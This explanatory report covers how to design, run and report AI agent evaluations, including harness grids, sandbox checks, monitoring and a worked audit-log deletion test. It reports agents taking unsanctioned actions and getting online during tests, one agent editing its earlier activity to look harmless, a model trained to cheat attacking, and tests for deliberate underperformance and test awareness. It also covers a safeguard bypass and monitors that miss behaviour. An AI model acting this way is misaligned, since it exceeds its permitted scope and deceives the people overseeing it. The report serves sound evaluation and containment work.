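Tests of safeguards need a strong attacker for the same reason. UK AISI's experts found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked across the harmful cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, and they built a custom harness to apply it automatically. A tester who only typed requests into a chat window could have missed how serious the weakness was. But OpenAI warns that an unrealistically large attack budget can make a weakness look more serious than it is.

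### One harness or several

Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. The evaluator can run every model in the same harness, which gives a clean ranking that holds only for that harness, or run every model in every harness.

The main objection to a fixed harness is that it favours some models. Zhang and colleagues cite a harness that scored lower with another model than with the one its developers had tuned it around. OpenAI suggests its own open-source agent, Codex CLI, as a possible shared harness for coding tests, but it presumably develops its models with Codex in mind, so a rival could fairly complain. A bare harness from a third party removes the conflict of interest, but it may still favour models that need little help.

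Running each model with each harness, in a grid, shows how much the ranking of the models depends on the harness. The smallest grid has two models and two harnesses that differ in some way likely to matter, such as how they handle errors. The tasks, their order, the grading, the model settings and the stopping rules stay the same.

Zhang and colleagues also want evaluators to count how often two models swap places when the harness changes. In their own grid of three models and three harnesses, they found six swaps in nine comparisons, the most such a grid can produce. But pure noise would produce 4.5 swaps on average, so the count means little unless repeated runs show that the gaps between models are real.

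Their whole grid cost about $216. Grids are much harder to afford for long cyber tests. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on UK AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168 and took about 15 hours. At that rate, the smallest grid, with four combinations and ten runs of each, would cost about $6,700 and take 600 hours of running time.

A compromise that takes less work is to choose a small set of harnesses in advance and use it for every model, as METR does for its time-horizon estimates. When METR moved to a different evaluation framework and expanded its tasks, it reported the change and retested models so that readers wouldn't mistake a new set-up for a better model.

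### Before the run

An evaluator can find many faults before paying for a full set of runs, for example by sending prepared calls through the parser. The valid calls should include cases that have caused trouble on real servers, such as a call that follows a sentence of ordinary text, several calls in one message, and a call in a conversation that already contains others. Each valid call should run exactly once. The invalid calls should include broken JSON and a call to a tool that doesn't exist, and each should return an error that the model can see. A call that the model only quotes as an example should not run. In the audit log test, one valid call should delete the log, to confirm that the harness records a real deletion.

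The evaluator also needs a reference solution, in which a script or a person completes the task with the same tools and limits as the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle. UK AISI is adding checks that the intended route to a solution works.

Checking the target only at the start of a run may not be enough. In two of Anthropic's incidents, the target became unreachable partway through, so the harness should also check it during the run. Submitting an empty answer to test the grading is also worthwhile, since ComtradeBench's old grading gave partial credit to an empty file.

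An evaluator should trigger the quit command in the finished harness and check that the run ends. Anthropic's rules for testers don't mention a way to quit, and nine days after publishing them, the company disclosed the run in which an early Opus 4.6 kept trying to abort and couldn't. If the evaluation is meant to predict how a product behaves, the model should have only the ways to quit that the product gives it, because an easy way to quit can change the result.

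Next, the evaluator should try to reach the outside from within the sandbox and check that the result matches the prompt's description of the network. Anthropic asks testers to verify the network before every evaluation and by default allows only one outside connection, to the model itself. The evaluator should also check internal services, because OpenAI's models got online through one.

Anthropic also wants testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by reading its configuration and then by trying to get out. People should supervise the test closely, and it should run with no internet connection and ideally with a second sandbox around the first. If the model finds no way out, this is only weak reassurance, because a longer attempt or a newer model might succeed.

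A sandbox can also reveal too much about the people running it. In April 2026, UK AISI put an agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can learn this much could easily work out that it is being tested.

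The prompt should state which targets and actions the evaluator permits. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did. Anthropic now asks testers to write the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements that the model has no access. An instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, whereas a statement becomes false and may lead the model to think that the internet is part of the simulation.

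Writing the scope into the prompt changes what a propensity test measures. If an evaluator wants to know whether a model leaves strangers alone without being told to, the test should omit that instruction and run in an environment where the model can't reach any strangers.

### After the run

An evaluator can't tell from a score alone whether the harness is broken or the model is weak or well-behaved, so somebody has to read the transcripts. With thousands of runs, another language model usually does most of the reading, and the evaluator has to check that model's work too.

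Anthropic's first search for its incidents missed one of them. Its wider search selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, for Claude to review. This search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it would have caught others like them, but weaker evidence about misconduct that involves no internet access.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses automated searches to look for tool failures, guessing and faulty answer formats. Kapoor and colleagues found the leaked test questions in a τ-bench harness through a search of this kind. UK AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators decide what to investigate in a run and check their interpretation against the transcript.

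NVIDIA has a method for sorting failed calls, which the evaluator can extend to whole runs to separate harness faults from model failures. A correct call that never ran is a harness fault, while a broken reply to a call that did run suggests a fault in the environment. If the tools worked and the model had accurate information, the model probably caused the failure. The evaluator can report the score with and without the unclear cases.

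After fixing a fault, the evaluator should repeat every run the fault affected, including the successful ones. Suppose a fault affected 20 runs, 10 of which succeeded anyway, and the model's true success rate is 60%. Repeating only the 10 failures would produce about 6 more successes, for a total of about 16 out of 20, or 80%. Repeating all 20 would produce about 12 successes, or 60%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest also measuring how often a run gets back on track within 1, 3, 5 or 10 steps of an error. A low rate would point to poor error messages or retry rules, though the model could also be the cause. They didn't measure this in their own grid, so its usefulness is unproven.

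In a capability test, the evaluator should report how many tasks the model refused and look for deliberate underperformance. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly by suggesting that high scores might block its release or lead to the removal of some of its knowledge. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But according to OpenAI, in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the versions without the incentive. The high scores are therefore weaker evidence against deliberate underperformance than they would seem on their own.

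In a propensity test, the evaluator should count the runs that reach each stage between a stated intention and an actual effect.

### What containment costs

With earlier models, UK AISI had accepted the risk of giving agents internet access, and it says it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough. Its staff must now justify internet access each time, and finer controls limit what agents can reach. By October 1, UK AISI had also introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations.

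Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It now asks outside testers who run unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use a sealed sandbox by default. It will consider internet access case by case, if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. A new monitor in its internal tests blocks a suspicious action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

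Live monitoring could have let UK AISI stop the agents' unsanctioned actions much sooner. The actions began on July 25, and a general security alert revealed them on July 28. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

These measures make tests less realistic. A sealed sandbox, for example, cuts the agent off from manuals and programs that an attacker could get online. Local copies help, but the evaluator has to guess which ones the agent will need.

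Real people disappear from the test as well, and the language models that play them may give the test away.

If a monitor ends a run at the first violation, the evaluator also can't see what the model would have done next. In UK AISI's test, a perfect monitor would have stopped each run after one unsanctioned action, and the evaluator would not have learned that an agent later edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The share of runs with a violation would still be accurate, but the evaluator would know much less about how serious the violations could become. One remedy is to continue the stopped run in a simulation, as Anthropic and UK AISI did in their replays.

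A monitor that is too strict will also end legitimate runs and lower the capability score, so a report should state how many runs the monitor stopped.

Monitors can miss things too. Anthropic ran an existing Claude Code monitor, not designed for these incidents, on the old transcripts. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic says its new monitors catch the behaviour reliably, but it built them after the incidents, so their reliability on unforeseen behaviour is unproven. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. A sandbox should therefore contain the model even if the monitor misses everything.

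The new rules may also make outside testers somewhat less independent. A tester who wants internet access for an unreleased Claude model now has to arrange that with Anthropic, which has an interest in the result.

### A worked report

Zhang and colleagues want every agent score to come with a "harness card" to show readers what might explain a difference between two scores. Its seven headings are execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. Execution includes time limits and network access, and context covers how the harness shortens old material.

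The paper's short example card for its most elaborate harness lists limits of 50 steps, 120 seconds per step and 32,000 tokens of model input, among other settings. It leaves out network access, although the card requires that field and the 2026 incidents showed how much network access can matter. The card also has no field for the wording of the prompt. OpenAI's list of what to report includes some other items the card lacks, such as the claim, the model's reasoning setting, the safeguards and the checks for cheating and evaluation awareness.

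Here is what a short report might contain for an invented evaluation. A company that sells a coding agent wants to know how often the agent responds to a user's request to free up disk space by deleting an audit log it should keep.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | How often the product, as sold, deletes a log that its instructions say to keep |
| Harness | The product's own, version 4.2, with its standard prompt, tools, reasoning setting and safeguards |
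| Environment | Real files in a sandbox, from 15 invented projects with 10 counted runs each |
| Network | None, which staff confirmed from inside the sandbox |
| Instruction | "Keep the audit log", in each project's notes |
| Limits | 60 turns, with a summary replacing older material after 100,000 tokens |
| Checks before the test | All prepared calls handled correctly, and a script freed enough space without touching the log |
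| Comparison without the instruction | Log deleted in 17 of 20 runs |
| Runs | 170 started, 8 lost to sandbox faults, 12 never opened the folder, 150 counted |
| Considered deleting the log | 9 of 150 |
| Wrote a call to delete it | 0 of 150 |
| Log missing afterwards | 0 of 150 |
| Mentioned that this might be a test | 6 of 150 |
| Result | 0%, with a 95% upper limit of about 2% |

Staff also read the 20 runs they left out and found no call to delete the log. Without this check, a parser fault could have hidden the runs the company was looking for.

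The comparison without the instruction shows that the agent can delete the log and that the harness records the deletion. Without this comparison, a broken tool could also explain the zeros. Anthropic had a similar check when it simulated the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight production models it tested attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that it had trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. The simulation could therefore detect the behaviour, at least in a model strongly inclined to it.

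The 2% limit comes from the chance of seeing 150 clean runs in a row. If the agent deleted the log 2% of the time, each run would have a 98% chance of being clean, and the chance that all 150 were clean would be 0.98 to the power of 150, or about 5%. Higher rates would make that result even less likely, so the company can exclude rates above about 2% with 95% confidence. It can't exclude 1%, because an agent with that rate would still produce 150 clean runs 22% of the time.

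Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, so excluding rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs. If customers make 50,000 such requests a month, a failure rate of 2% would mean 1,000 deleted logs a month.

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, and ten runs on the same project may not be. In the worst case, the project entirely determines what the agent does, and the company has only 15 independent observations. It could then rule out only that more than about 18% of projects lead to a deletion.

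The limit also applies only to tasks like those in the test, run in the same harness and environment. Suppose version 4.3 of the product summarises older material sooner, and the summary leaves out the instruction to keep the log. The model would be the same, but its conditions would be closer to those of the comparison runs, in which it deleted the log 17 times out of 20.
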